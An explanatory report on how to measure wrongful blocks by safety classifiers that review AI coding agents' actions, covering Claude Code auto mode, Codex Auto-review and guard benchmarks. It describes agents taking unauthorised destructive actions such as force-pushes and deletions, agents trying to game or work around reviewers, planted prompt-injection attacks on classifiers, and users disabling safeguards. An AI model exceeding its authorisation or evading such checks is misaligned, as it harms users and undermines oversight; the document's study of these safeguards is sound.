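# Wrongful blocks of AI agents' actions: how to count them and what they cost

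## What a wrongful block is and how its rate is defined

A wrongful block occurs when a safety check stops an AI agent from doing something harmless that its user wanted done. Engineers usually call it a false positive. Every system that screens for rare dangers makes this error, including those that check card payments, network traffic and hospital drug orders. A wrongful block can interrupt an agent two hours into a job, with half the files already changed, whereas a chatbot's wrongful refusal leaves a question unanswered.

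Some users of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, encountered a clear case of wrongful blocking in July 2026. It involved pushes, the commands programmers use to send new work to a repository, an online store of a project's files and their history. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, reports that OpenAI released a version on 9 July with new instructions for the model that reviews the agent's actions. According to the post, the reviewer then began to treat ordinary pushes to users' own private repositories as data theft, and OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later. The release note quoted in the post mentions a "prompting regression" but not pushes, so the blog is the only source for that detail. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rival coding agent, also lists pushing to your own repos among the most common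 false positives.

### Agents, actions and safeguards

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-using agent as a language model joined to a runtime, the software that turns the model's output into operations on outside systems. An action is one step that the agent takes through a tool, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file change or a purchase. The model receives the result of each action and then chooses the next one, and a long task can take hundreds of actions. Some actions are hard or impossible to undo, so a check is most useful before the action runs.

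A safeguard is any check that can stop an action or a request before it takes effect. Some safeguards are fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands. A sandbox confines the agent to certain folders and usually cuts off its network access. Other safeguards are language models, usually called classifiers, that read the proposed action and return a verdict. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* lists what one such reviewer is meant to stop: sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords and session tokens, weakening security settings broadly or persistently, and destroying things beyond repair. Users are more likely to object to the reviewer's verdicts than to this list.

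A stop can be a denial, a pause, a fallback or an account restriction. A denial prevents the action from running, and the agent usually receives a reason and may try something else. A pause holds the action until the user approves it. Pausing a harmless action that the user would have approved is also a wrongful block, which is trivial if the user is at the desk but serious if the user has gone to bed. In a fallback, a less capable model answers the request. An account restriction goes furthest because it affects more than the current task. The blog post on Codex describes both fallbacks and account restrictions at OpenAI, where a classifier for cyber risk diverts suspicious traffic from GPT-5.6 Sol to the weaker GPT-5.2, or hides the response and warns the user of a flag on the account. Both are hard to include in a count of blocked actions, because a fallback is easy to overlook when the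 user still gets an answer, and a single account flag may disrupt weeks of work.

### When an action is benign

An action is benign if it is harmless in effect and the user authorised it, or would have done so if asked. A safeguard can rarely determine either from the command alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a push command that is routine when the code goes to the team's private repository but a leak when it goes to a public one. Dai and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent for a small function that returns the first half of a command for deleting an entire disk, then for another that returns the second half, and finally asks the agent to run the two together. The last request looks innocent to anyone who has not read the earlier ones.

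The command alone also doesn't show whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a trial version of the product's classifier that saw the agent's tool calls but none of the user's messages. This version let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

An action can be harmful but authorised, or harmless but unauthorised. When Anthropic reviewed flagged sessions, it graded harm and authorisation on separate scales of 0 to 10. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The authorisation scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. A harmless action that the user explicitly requested is benign by any definition. Most disputes are about actions that score low on both scales.

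A user might tell an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent searches the running jobs, picks the one with the closest name and tries to delete it. Anthropic counts this as an action to block, because the job might have belonged to somebody else. If it was the right job, the user lost time to a block on exactly what they wanted, but the safeguard's designer can still reasonably say that the agent was guessing. It is fairer to grade the safeguard on what anyone could have known at the time, since the outcome can't be known in advance. An estimate of the total harm blocks do to users should instead be based on the outcome.

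Vague requests cause the other common dispute. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel lines of work in a repository, and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop. Claude Code's classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. According to Anthropic's documentation, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex also weighs the request, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that it approves nominally risky actions when the user has explicitly asked for them. Rules like these will block some actions that users wanted but requested loosely, and whether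 those blocks are wrongful depends on how much a loose request authorises.

Someone has to settle such cases before a rate can be published. One shortcut is to treat whatever users approved as benign, and Trębacz and colleagues measured their reviewer's acceptance rate against user-approved actions. But people also approve actions out of habit, without reading them.

### Four outcomes and three rates

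Once every action is labeled benign or dangerous, each of the safeguard's decisions falls into one of four categories. The table shows the counts for an invented example in which an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the safeguard blocks 0.5% of the benign actions and 90% of the dangerous ones.

| | Benign action (9,990) | Dangerous action (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard blocks it** | Wrongful block: about 50 | Right block: 9 |
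| **Safeguard lets it run** | Right pass: about 9,940 | Miss: 1 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign actions that the safeguard blocks, here 50 out of 9,990, or 0.5%. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that it blocks, here 9 out of 10. Many sources report its complement, the false-negative rate. The wrong share of blocks is the share of blocks that stopped benign actions, here 50 out of 59, or about 85%.

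So a safeguard that allows 99.5% of harmless actions is still wrong in more than five of every six blocks. Users can use the false-positive rate to estimate how often their harmless work will be blocked, and the wrong share to judge how seriously to take each block.

The gap between them comes from the base rate, meaning how common dangerous actions are among all actions checked. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *c* the catch rate, then

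wrong share of blocks = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *c* × *b*].

When *b* is tiny, most blocks fall on benign actions because there are so many of them. Raising the catch rate to 100% gives 10 right blocks in the example and lowers the wrong share only to 83%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, leaves about 5 wrongful blocks against 9 right ones, a wrong share of 36%. The wrong share falls by almost the same amount if the safeguard stays the same but dangerous actions become ten times as common. A wrong share measured at one company is therefore a poor guide to the wrong share at another company whose agents do different work.

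This argument was familiar in computer security long before coding agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms were the limiting factor for systems that watch a network for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

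Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. Only 2 records in 100,000 therefore relate to an attack. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. He expected a security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before the share of real ones fell that low, but his evidence came from studies of power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in intrusion detection. The numbers of records and attacks were also assumptions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, argues that responding to every alarm is costly and that responding to none makes the detector useless.

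The same arithmetic applies to agents, but the consequences differ. An intrusion alarm usually goes to an analyst, who can investigate and dismiss it, whereas a block stops the agent's work before anyone has judged whether the block was right.

The labelling of disputed cases can change these figures a good deal, even when the safeguard stays the same. Suppose that 10 of the 50 wrongful blocks in the table were guesses like the one about the cluster job, and that a stricter labeller moves them to the dangerous column. The false-positive rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, the catch rate rises from 90% to 95%, and the share of blocks that are wrongful drops from 85% to 68%.

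### From one action to a whole task

Users think in tasks, and a task contains many actions. If each benign action runs the same risk *f* of a wrongful block, independently of the others, then a task with *n* checked actions meets at least one wrongful block with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

(1 − *f*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* actions get through. If *f* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 10% for a task of 20 actions, about 63% for 200 actions, and more than 99% for 1,000 actions. Lowering the chance for 200 actions to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.026%, or one wrongful block in roughly 3,900 benign actions. *n* counts only the actions that the safeguard checks. In Claude Code, the classifier doesn't check when the agent reads files or edits them inside the project folder, so a long session may contain fewer checks than its length suggests.

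The formula's weak point is its assumption that wrongful blocks are independent. Real ones cluster, because whatever caused one is usually still there a minute later. If the safeguard does not recognise a company's server as trusted, it will stop the second upload for the same reason as the first. Anthropic tells users that repeated denials for one destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context. The type of work also matters. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* collects complaints from security engineers and system administrators, whose ordinary vocabulary (tokens, payloads, exfiltration) resembles an attacker's. The post also claims that suspicion builds up over a session until harmless commands look suspicious, but this is an outsider's inference from users' reports.

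Clustering changes how many tasks wrongful blocks affect and how badly. If *f* is again 0.5%, 1,000 tasks of 200 benign actions each would produce 1,000 wrongful blocks. If the blocks were independent, they would affect about 633 tasks, mostly once or twice each. If they came ten to a task, they would affect only 100 tasks but probably ruin many of them. Claude Code stops relying on its classifier after three denials in a row and hands the decisions back to the user. Independent errors would cause three wrongful denials in a row in roughly one task of this length in 40,000, but if the classifier doesn't recognise a server the agent is using, this could happen within a few hours.

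Counting the sessions affected by wrongful blocks avoids the formula, but somebody must first label each block as correct or wrongful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure includes both correct and wrongful blocks, so it cannot show how much legitimate work the classifier slowed.

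The consequences of a wrongful block depend on what the agent and the user do next. In the mildest case, the agent retries, finds another permitted route and loses a few seconds; completing the task this way is called recovery. If it finds no such route, it waits for the user, and the task may fail if nobody answers. Users who encounter this often enough look for workarounds, such as rewording requests to avoid suspicious terms or writing a standing rule that permits whole families of commands. Some switch the safeguard off and let the agent act in bypass mode, without permission checks, which also exposes them to dangerous actions. Others give up on the product. The break-even probability is the chance of harm above which blocking an action is better on average than letting it run. It depends on how bad these outcomes are and how bad the prevented harm would have been.

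## Claude Code's auto mode: wrongful blocks counted per action

In auto mode, Claude Code sends an agent's actions to a second model, the classifier, for approval instead of asking the user. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and began making auto mode the default in August. Published false-positive rates for the classifier range from 0.4% to 31.9%, mostly because testers counted different sets of actions.

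### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching code, and anything the user has permitted by a standing rule. When auto mode starts, it suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. It also lets the agent create and edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review those changes through version control. The classifier judges the remaining actions, mainly shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

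The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model reads the session so far and gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". An action that passes runs at once. If the model flags the action, it gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before answering. Only this second verdict can deny the action. Anthropic chose two stages to reduce errors and save money, because careful reasoning about every command would be expensive.

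The classifier checks the action against a list of block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It removed the tool results because attackers can plant instructions in files and web pages.

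These omissions can also lead to wrongful blocks. If an agent looks up a job number and then cancels that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the number from the lookup or made it up. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a similar case. The classifier blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. The agent can clear the block by repeating the command with the folder's path written out.

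### Anthropic's test of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions. The second was 52 "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. In each case, an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

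| | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If all 10,000 calls were benign, the second stage reversed about 810 of 850 wrongful blocks. It also let through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the second stage prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. If 1,000 were dangerous, it would prevent about 730 wrongful blocks but let through about 100 more dangerous actions, which few people would accept.

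Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate. Sampling error alone would put the false-positive rate between 0.3% and 0.5%, while 9 misses out of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

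A bigger doubt about the 0.4% is how the calls were labeled. Anthropic doesn't explain who judged the 10,000 calls to be benign. It may have assumed that ordinary employee traffic was harmless and counted every block as wrongful. Some of the 40 or so blocks could then have been right, which would make the true rate lower. Or reviewers may have excluded blocks they thought were justified, in which case the rate depends on how readily they accepted a block as justified.

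Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the 10,000 include calls that bypass the classifier, such as file reads. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a dataset for comparing safeguards on identical actions, suggests how much this matters. It contains 4,000 tool calls by developers running Claude Code in bypass mode. Auto mode's routing rules would have sent only 2,110 of them to the classifier, nearly all of them shell commands. The other 1,890 were file reads and edits that would have run without a check. With that mix, a rate of 0.4% over all calls would be about 0.76% over the calls the classifier judged.

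Despite its name, *SWE-BENIGN* does not yet label its calls for harm, and it warns against treating a block rate on the dataset as the false-positive rate of a deployed product. The sample is also narrow, covering only 61 users. In the larger pool it was drawn from, five of the 69 users produced about half of the calls.

### A test built from ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on the kind of request that is hardest for it. They wrote 128 prompts, called AmPermBench, covering four maintenance jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they might cover and how much was at stake. In the job-cancelling prompts, the wording ranged from naming the job to only remarking that a stale job "could use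 attention". The researchers used the ticket number, owner and environment in each prompt to list the authorised targets.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with imitation versions of the usual tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another model, Claude Opus, labelled each action by checking its targets against the list. A human independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44.

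| Job | Benign actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 6 of 57 | 15 of 32 |
| Deleting stored files | 1 of 4 | 6 of 84 |
| Deleting branches | 2 of 10 | 5 of 22 |
| Restarting services | 13 of 40 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 27 of 142 (19.0%) |

Auto mode blocked benign and dangerous actions at almost the same rate, so on this workload a block was almost no evidence of whether the action was dangerous. This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which ran without a check. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it blocked 22 of 69 benign ones (31.9%) and 27 of 91 dangerous ones (29.7%).

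More than half of the wrongful blocks involved service restarts. Ji and colleagues note that the agent often retried a blocked restart and that each retry added another wrongful block to the count, so there were fewer than 22 separate mistakes. The false-positive rate was 9.2% for requests involving test systems or other low-risk targets and 34.8% for those involving production systems or other shared resources.

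The labels also differ from those under Anthropic's own rules. Ji and colleagues count an action as benign if it affects only authorised targets, even if the agent guessed. Anthropic wants the classifier to block such guesses. Some of the 22 blocks would therefore be correct by Anthropic's standard, but the published counts don't show how many.

It is also unclear whether the blocks helped. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 in bypass mode. The whole gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the agent had 19 safe completions in auto mode and 14 in bypass mode. The researchers credit the classifier with stopping unauthorised restarts in production, but their table shows only one correct block for those tasks. They ran each prompt once in each mode, so the difference may be due to chance.

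### Why 0.4% and 31.9% can both be right

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on the mix of benign actions it is measured on. Suppose the classifier never blocks an easy benign action but blocks 31.9% of the hard ones. Its overall rate will be 0.4% if one benign action in 80 is hard, and 31.9% if all of them are.

Anthropic's sample came from its employees' everyday work, most of which was presumably easy. AmPermBench deliberately leaves out easy actions and places authorised targets beside forbidden ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in workload and don't dispute Anthropic's figure.

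To predict its own rate, a team needs to know how much of its work resembles each test. For agents that mostly run test suites and install listed packages, 0.4% may be a fair guess, but a team whose agents administer production systems should expect a higher rate. The rate also depends on configuration. By default, the classifier treats a company's other repositories and servers as external, and Anthropic advises administrators to list the ones they trust so that it stops blocking routine internal work.

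### From actions to sessions

At 0.4% per action, the formula for a whole task gives an 8% chance of at least one wrongful block in 20 checked actions, 33% in 100 and 55% in 200. The closest published figure from real use comes from the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a denial. Vorwerck (2026) attributes this figure to the team's own analysis of transcripts since mid-May 2026, in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog.

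A rate of 0.4% would produce wrongful blocks in 10% of sessions if each session contained about 26 checked actions. That is plausible for short sessions, and one Gusto engineer describes working in bursts of about twenty minutes. If the typical session had 200 checked actions, the same 10% would imply a false-positive rate of no more than about 0.05% if blocks were independent, though the rate per action could be higher if they clustered. Vorwerck gives no session lengths, so we can't use the Gusto figure to confirm or refute Anthropic's 0.4%.

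The comparison also needs caution because Gusto's engineers do different work from Anthropic's, and Vorwerck doesn't specify whether all the transcripts came from sessions in auto mode. Some of the denials were probably correct, so 10% is an upper limit on the share of those sessions with a wrongful block. Chad Kunsman, the engineer who works in short bursts, told Vorwerck that the classifier had stopped his agent when it was drifting from his original request, and that the stop made sense.

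### What happens after a denial

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. Anthropic argues that this makes false positives tolerable because a wrongful block leads to one retry and the agent "usually finds an alternative path". It doesn't report how often the agent succeeds.

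According to Anthropic's current documentation, when an action is blocked in most sessions, the agent now receives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", without a written explanation. The user can overrule many blocks in the conversation by naming the action and its exact target.

Claude Code hands decisions back to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. The limits are meant to stop an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 checked actions for wrongful blocks alone to reach the limit of 20. The limit of three is easier to reach by mistake, because wrongful blocks cluster.

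Wrongful blocks used to do much more harm when no user was present, for instance in a script running overnight. Under the design of March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocks, because there was no user to ask. Three wrongful blocks in a row could stop the rest of the night's work. Anthropic has since changed this so that the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent continues. Wrongful blocks now do less harm, but an agent that really is misbehaving can keep trying for the rest of the run.

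Some denials involve no judgement of danger. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions, and Claude Code denies an action if its review times out or the result is unreadable. Blocking a harmless command for this reason is a wrongful block, but a test of the classifier's verdicts would not count it.

### Figures since August 2026

The 0.4% describes an older version of auto mode. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has also changed the rules. The default list had just over 20 block rules in March, and the current documentation has more than 40 entries. But the classifier now normally allows pushing directly to a repository's main branch, which was on the March list.

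When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it published new evidence about dangerous actions but no new false-positive rate. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had attacked the classifier with artificial threats, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It is unknown whether the classifier also began to block more harmless work. The trade-off between the two stages in March suggests that Anthropic should have checked this.

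A newer figure comes from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the company. The researchers built 102 pairs of coding tasks. Within each pair, the files, request and command are identical except for the code inside a tool that the command runs. In the dangerous version, the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, while in the "safe twin" it is harmless. Any block of the safe twin's command is wrongful by design, so nobody has to argue about whether it was justified.

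Auto mode blocked the command in 4 of the 102 safe twins, or 3.9%. With so few blocks, the true rate for such tasks could be from about 1.5% to 10%. This is a rate per task instead of per action, and the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so it doesn't measure auto mode as most people use it. Auto mode also did little to stop the dangerous versions, 62.7% of which ended in harm. The classifier judges the command mainly by its text, which in these tasks is the same whether the tool is safe or not.

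Wu and colleagues then tested a way round this limitation. Their own approver, a language model that read the full conversation, blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. They next ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, without network access, and gave the approver a short report of what the command had done. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The report reduced both wrongful blocks and misses, whereas auto mode's second stage had reduced wrongful blocks but increased misses. A trial run can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, and the researchers didn't test the method against attackers who knew about it.

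## Codex Auto-review: what happens to the task after a block

In Codex's Auto-review mode, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent decides, instead of the user, whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that, within OpenAI, Codex went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's denials. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude Code's agent recovers from a denial.

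### How Auto-review works

In its default mode, Codex works inside the sandbox and must ask permission to go beyond the sandbox's limits, for instance to download a package, change a file in another folder or open a new website. Auto-review keeps the same limits and changes only who answers the request. The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job.

The reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, it typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer could check where an agent got the number of a job it is trying to cancel, which should prevent some wrongful blocks.

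Showing the reviewer tool results exposes it to instructions that attackers plant in them. In tests with artificial attacks of this kind, the reviewer stopped 99.3% of attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They argue that the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because those actions weren't serious enough to block, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement over which actions should be blocked.

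### From 10,000 actions to seven denials

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its use inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they needed no review. The other 720 went to the reviewer.

| Outcome | Actions | Share of the 720 reviewed | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 713 | 99.0% | 7.13% |
| Reviewer denied | 7 | 0.97% | 0.07% |
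| – agent continued by a safer route | 4 | 0.56% | 0.04% |
| – agent stopped and asked the user | 3 | 0.42% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's two published approval rates, 99.1% and 99.93%, are based on the same denials but different totals. The reviewer denies about 1% of the requests it receives. Only 7.2% of actions lead to a request, so it denies about 0.07% of all actions. The 99.93% rate counts the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox as approved, although the reviewer never saw them.

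Either rate can change without any change in the number of denials. If Codex took another 10,000 harmless steps inside the sandbox to do the same work, the rate for all actions would rise to about 99.97%, but users would still get seven denials. If an administrator wrote rules that let 360 routine requests out of the 720 run without review, the reviewer would still deny seven of the remaining 360, so its approval rate would fall to 98.1%. Users would be slightly better off, though, because they would wait for fewer reviews. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one that permits only a project's test command. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists company rules that let Codex view proposed code changes and inspect running services without approval.

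A user can estimate how often a task will be interrupted by applying the rate per action to all its actions, or the rate per reviewed action to only those reviewed. If denials were independent, a task of 200 actions, about 14 of them reviewed, would have a 13% chance of at least one denial and a 6% chance of stopping for the user. For 1,000 actions, the chances would be 50% and 26%. These are rough estimates, since Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's settings.

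Without Auto-review, Codex would have paused for the user 720 times in the snapshot, and nearly all of those pauses would probably have been wrongful blocks, holding up harmless actions that the user then approved. With Auto-review, there were at most seven wrongful denials. Trębacz and colleagues report a roughly 200-fold reduction in stops for human approval, close to the snapshot's drop from 720 to 3.

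Anthropic's 0.4% for Claude Code may cover only calls that the classifier judged. If so, Codex's 0.97% is a better comparison than its 0.07%, and Claude Code has the lower rate. The two companies also labelled their actions differently, so neither comparison is exact.

### User approval as a yardstick

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were wrongful. The 99.1% figure is more informative because Trębacz and colleagues measured it on March 2026 requests that users inside OpenAI had approved. If all those requests were harmless and wanted, the remaining 0.9% is the reviewer's false-positive rate.

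Careless approvals, which Trębacz and colleagues give as one of their reasons for building Auto-review, make this count of wrongful blocks too high. If a user approved a dangerous command without reading it and the reviewer denied the same command in the test, the test would count a correct block as friction.

The error could be large. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. If it catches real cases equally well and 1% of the approved requests were dangerous, correct blocks would account for the entire 0.9%. If only 0.2% were dangerous, correct blocks would account for about a fifth of the 0.9%, and the false-positive rate would be about 0.7%. Someone would have to reread the denied requests to find the actual rate.

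Users' careless approvals also hide the reviewer's misses. If a user approved a dangerous command and the reviewer approves it too, the test counts that as a success. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so an acceptance rate means little without the share of dangerous commands the reviewer blocks.

The sample also omits commands that users had already exempted from approval. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had exempted every command beginning with "python". Such commands can do almost anything, so the reviewer might have denied them more or less often than the commands in the sample.

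### After a denial

When the reviewer denies a request, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround or an indirect command. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative". If it can't find one, it must stop and ask the user.

This instruction suits correct blocks better than wrongful ones. An agent that tried to delete a whole folder can often delete only the files it created. But if the reviewer mistakes the user's own repository for an untrusted destination, there may be no safer way to push code there, and the agent has to stop or skip that step. Recovery may therefore be less common after wrongful blocks than after correct ones. Trębacz and colleagues don't separate the two or explain who judged whether a solution was acceptable. In the snapshot, agents recovered in four of seven cases, which illustrates the overall figure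 but is too small a sample to test it.

Codex also abandons its current turn, meaning its work on the user's latest message, after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. This limit is partly meant to stop the agent from gaming the reviewer. It ends the turn whether the agent keeps trying something dangerous or the reviewer is repeating a mistake.

Codex lists up to 10 recent denials, and the user can approve one of them for a single retry of exactly the same action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which considers the user's approval but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. A harmless action can therefore stay blocked even after the user explicitly approves it. If a review times out, the agent receives a message that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

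### The friction OpenAI tracks

Trębacz and colleagues write that, once Auto-review is in use, OpenAI monitors how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or rejects, how much delay reviews add, how often users override denials, and which commands often need review. They give figures for the requests and approvals, but not for the delay, the overrides, or the commands.

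The delay from reviews could matter more than the denials. If each review took five seconds, 720 reviews would add an hour of waiting, most of it for harmless actions. Counting overrides would help check the 99.1% figure, because a user who reverses a specific denial has probably thought about it more than one who clicks through a routine prompt. But the count would leave out many wrongful blocks, since users have little reason to override a denial that the agent has already worked around.

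By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used in the Codex desktop app within OpenAI. This is weak evidence that employees found the friction tolerable, because the settings OpenAI published in May for its own deployment require the sandbox and so rule out Full Access, the mode without one. Outside OpenAI, users can switch from Auto-review to Full Access. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that GPT-5.6's unexpected file deletions most commonly occurred in Full Access.

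OpenAI has another safeguard, an agent that reviews code for mistakes. It accepted that the agent would find a modestly smaller share of problems so that more of the agent's warnings would be right, because it reasoned that people bypass a system that gives many false warnings.

### The July 2026 rollback

An approval rate applies only to the version of the reviewer it was measured on. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, version 0.144.0 of Codex CLI introduced the faulty instructions of July 2026, and version 0.144.2 removed them. The post quotes a release note about restoring "the previous Guardian auto-review policy, request format, and tool behavior" (Guardian is another name for the reviewer). OpenAI therefore reversed three things together, and the note doesn't show which one caused the trouble or whether it involved pushes.

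The post presents the rollback as the climax of months of complaints on Codex's public issue tracker. The complaints it lists are about the cyber-risk classifier, a separate safeguard, so they are weak evidence of how often Auto-review denies harmless requests.

An overall approval rate can hide a serious fault in a new version. Suppose pushes make up 2% of reviewed requests and an update makes the reviewer deny all of them. In the snapshot, this would add about 14 denials to the existing seven. The approval rate would fall from 99.0% to 97.1% for reviewed requests, and from 99.93% to 99.79% for all actions. Both rates would still look excellent, even though nobody could push code. Counting denials by command would expose the problem much sooner.

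Tests can catch large mistakes in new instructions for such a reviewer, although, as *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* argues, no set of tests can guarantee an improvement. OpenAI could run each new version on the approved requests from March and look for common commands that the reviewer now denies.

The reviewer has kept changing since April, when OpenAI published its figures and the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, reports that version 0.146.1, released on 5 August, changed how models with strong cyber abilities interact with the approval system. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release notes, lists more changes in version 0.170.0, released on 18 November. They affect how Codex selects the reviewer, how it reuses the reviewer's history and how much of the reviewer's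 limited input it reserves for certain command results. Changes like the last two could alter verdicts, but the notes for that version give no new approval rate.

Customers can also change the reviewer's policy. A company can replace part of it, and users can write their own if the company allows it, so OpenAI's figures may not apply to them even if the software is the same. Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews on the user's machine by default. A team can use them to count its denials after each update, but someone still has to judge which ones were wrongful.

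## Guard benchmarks: how often a block makes a benign task fail

Researchers can measure how many tasks fail because of wrongful blocks by running an agent on the same harmless tasks with and without the safeguard and comparing how many it completes. A false-positive rate doesn't provide this number. In tests published in 2026, results ranged from slightly more tasks completed with the safeguard to none completed.

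### The with-and-without comparison

These benchmarks usually call a safeguard a "guard" and one run of an agent on one task an "episode". Researchers keep the agent, tools and tasks the same and change only the guard. At the end of each episode, a program checks the result, for instance whether a refund went to the right card.

The number of tasks lost depends on how often wrongful blocks occur and on what happens after them. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks something in a share *w* of benign tasks. If the agent would have completed a share *u* of those tasks without the guard but completes only a share *r* with it, the overall completion rate falls by

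*w*(*u* − *r*).

A guard that interrupts 20% of benign tasks and lowers their completion rate from 90% to 80% causes 2 extra failures per 100 tasks. A guard that interrupts only 5% but leaves the agent no way to finish them lowers their completion rate from 90% to zero, which causes 4.5. The second guard causes more than twice as many failures despite its lower false-positive rate. The formula doesn't account for benign tasks that a guard can save by stopping the agent's own mistake.

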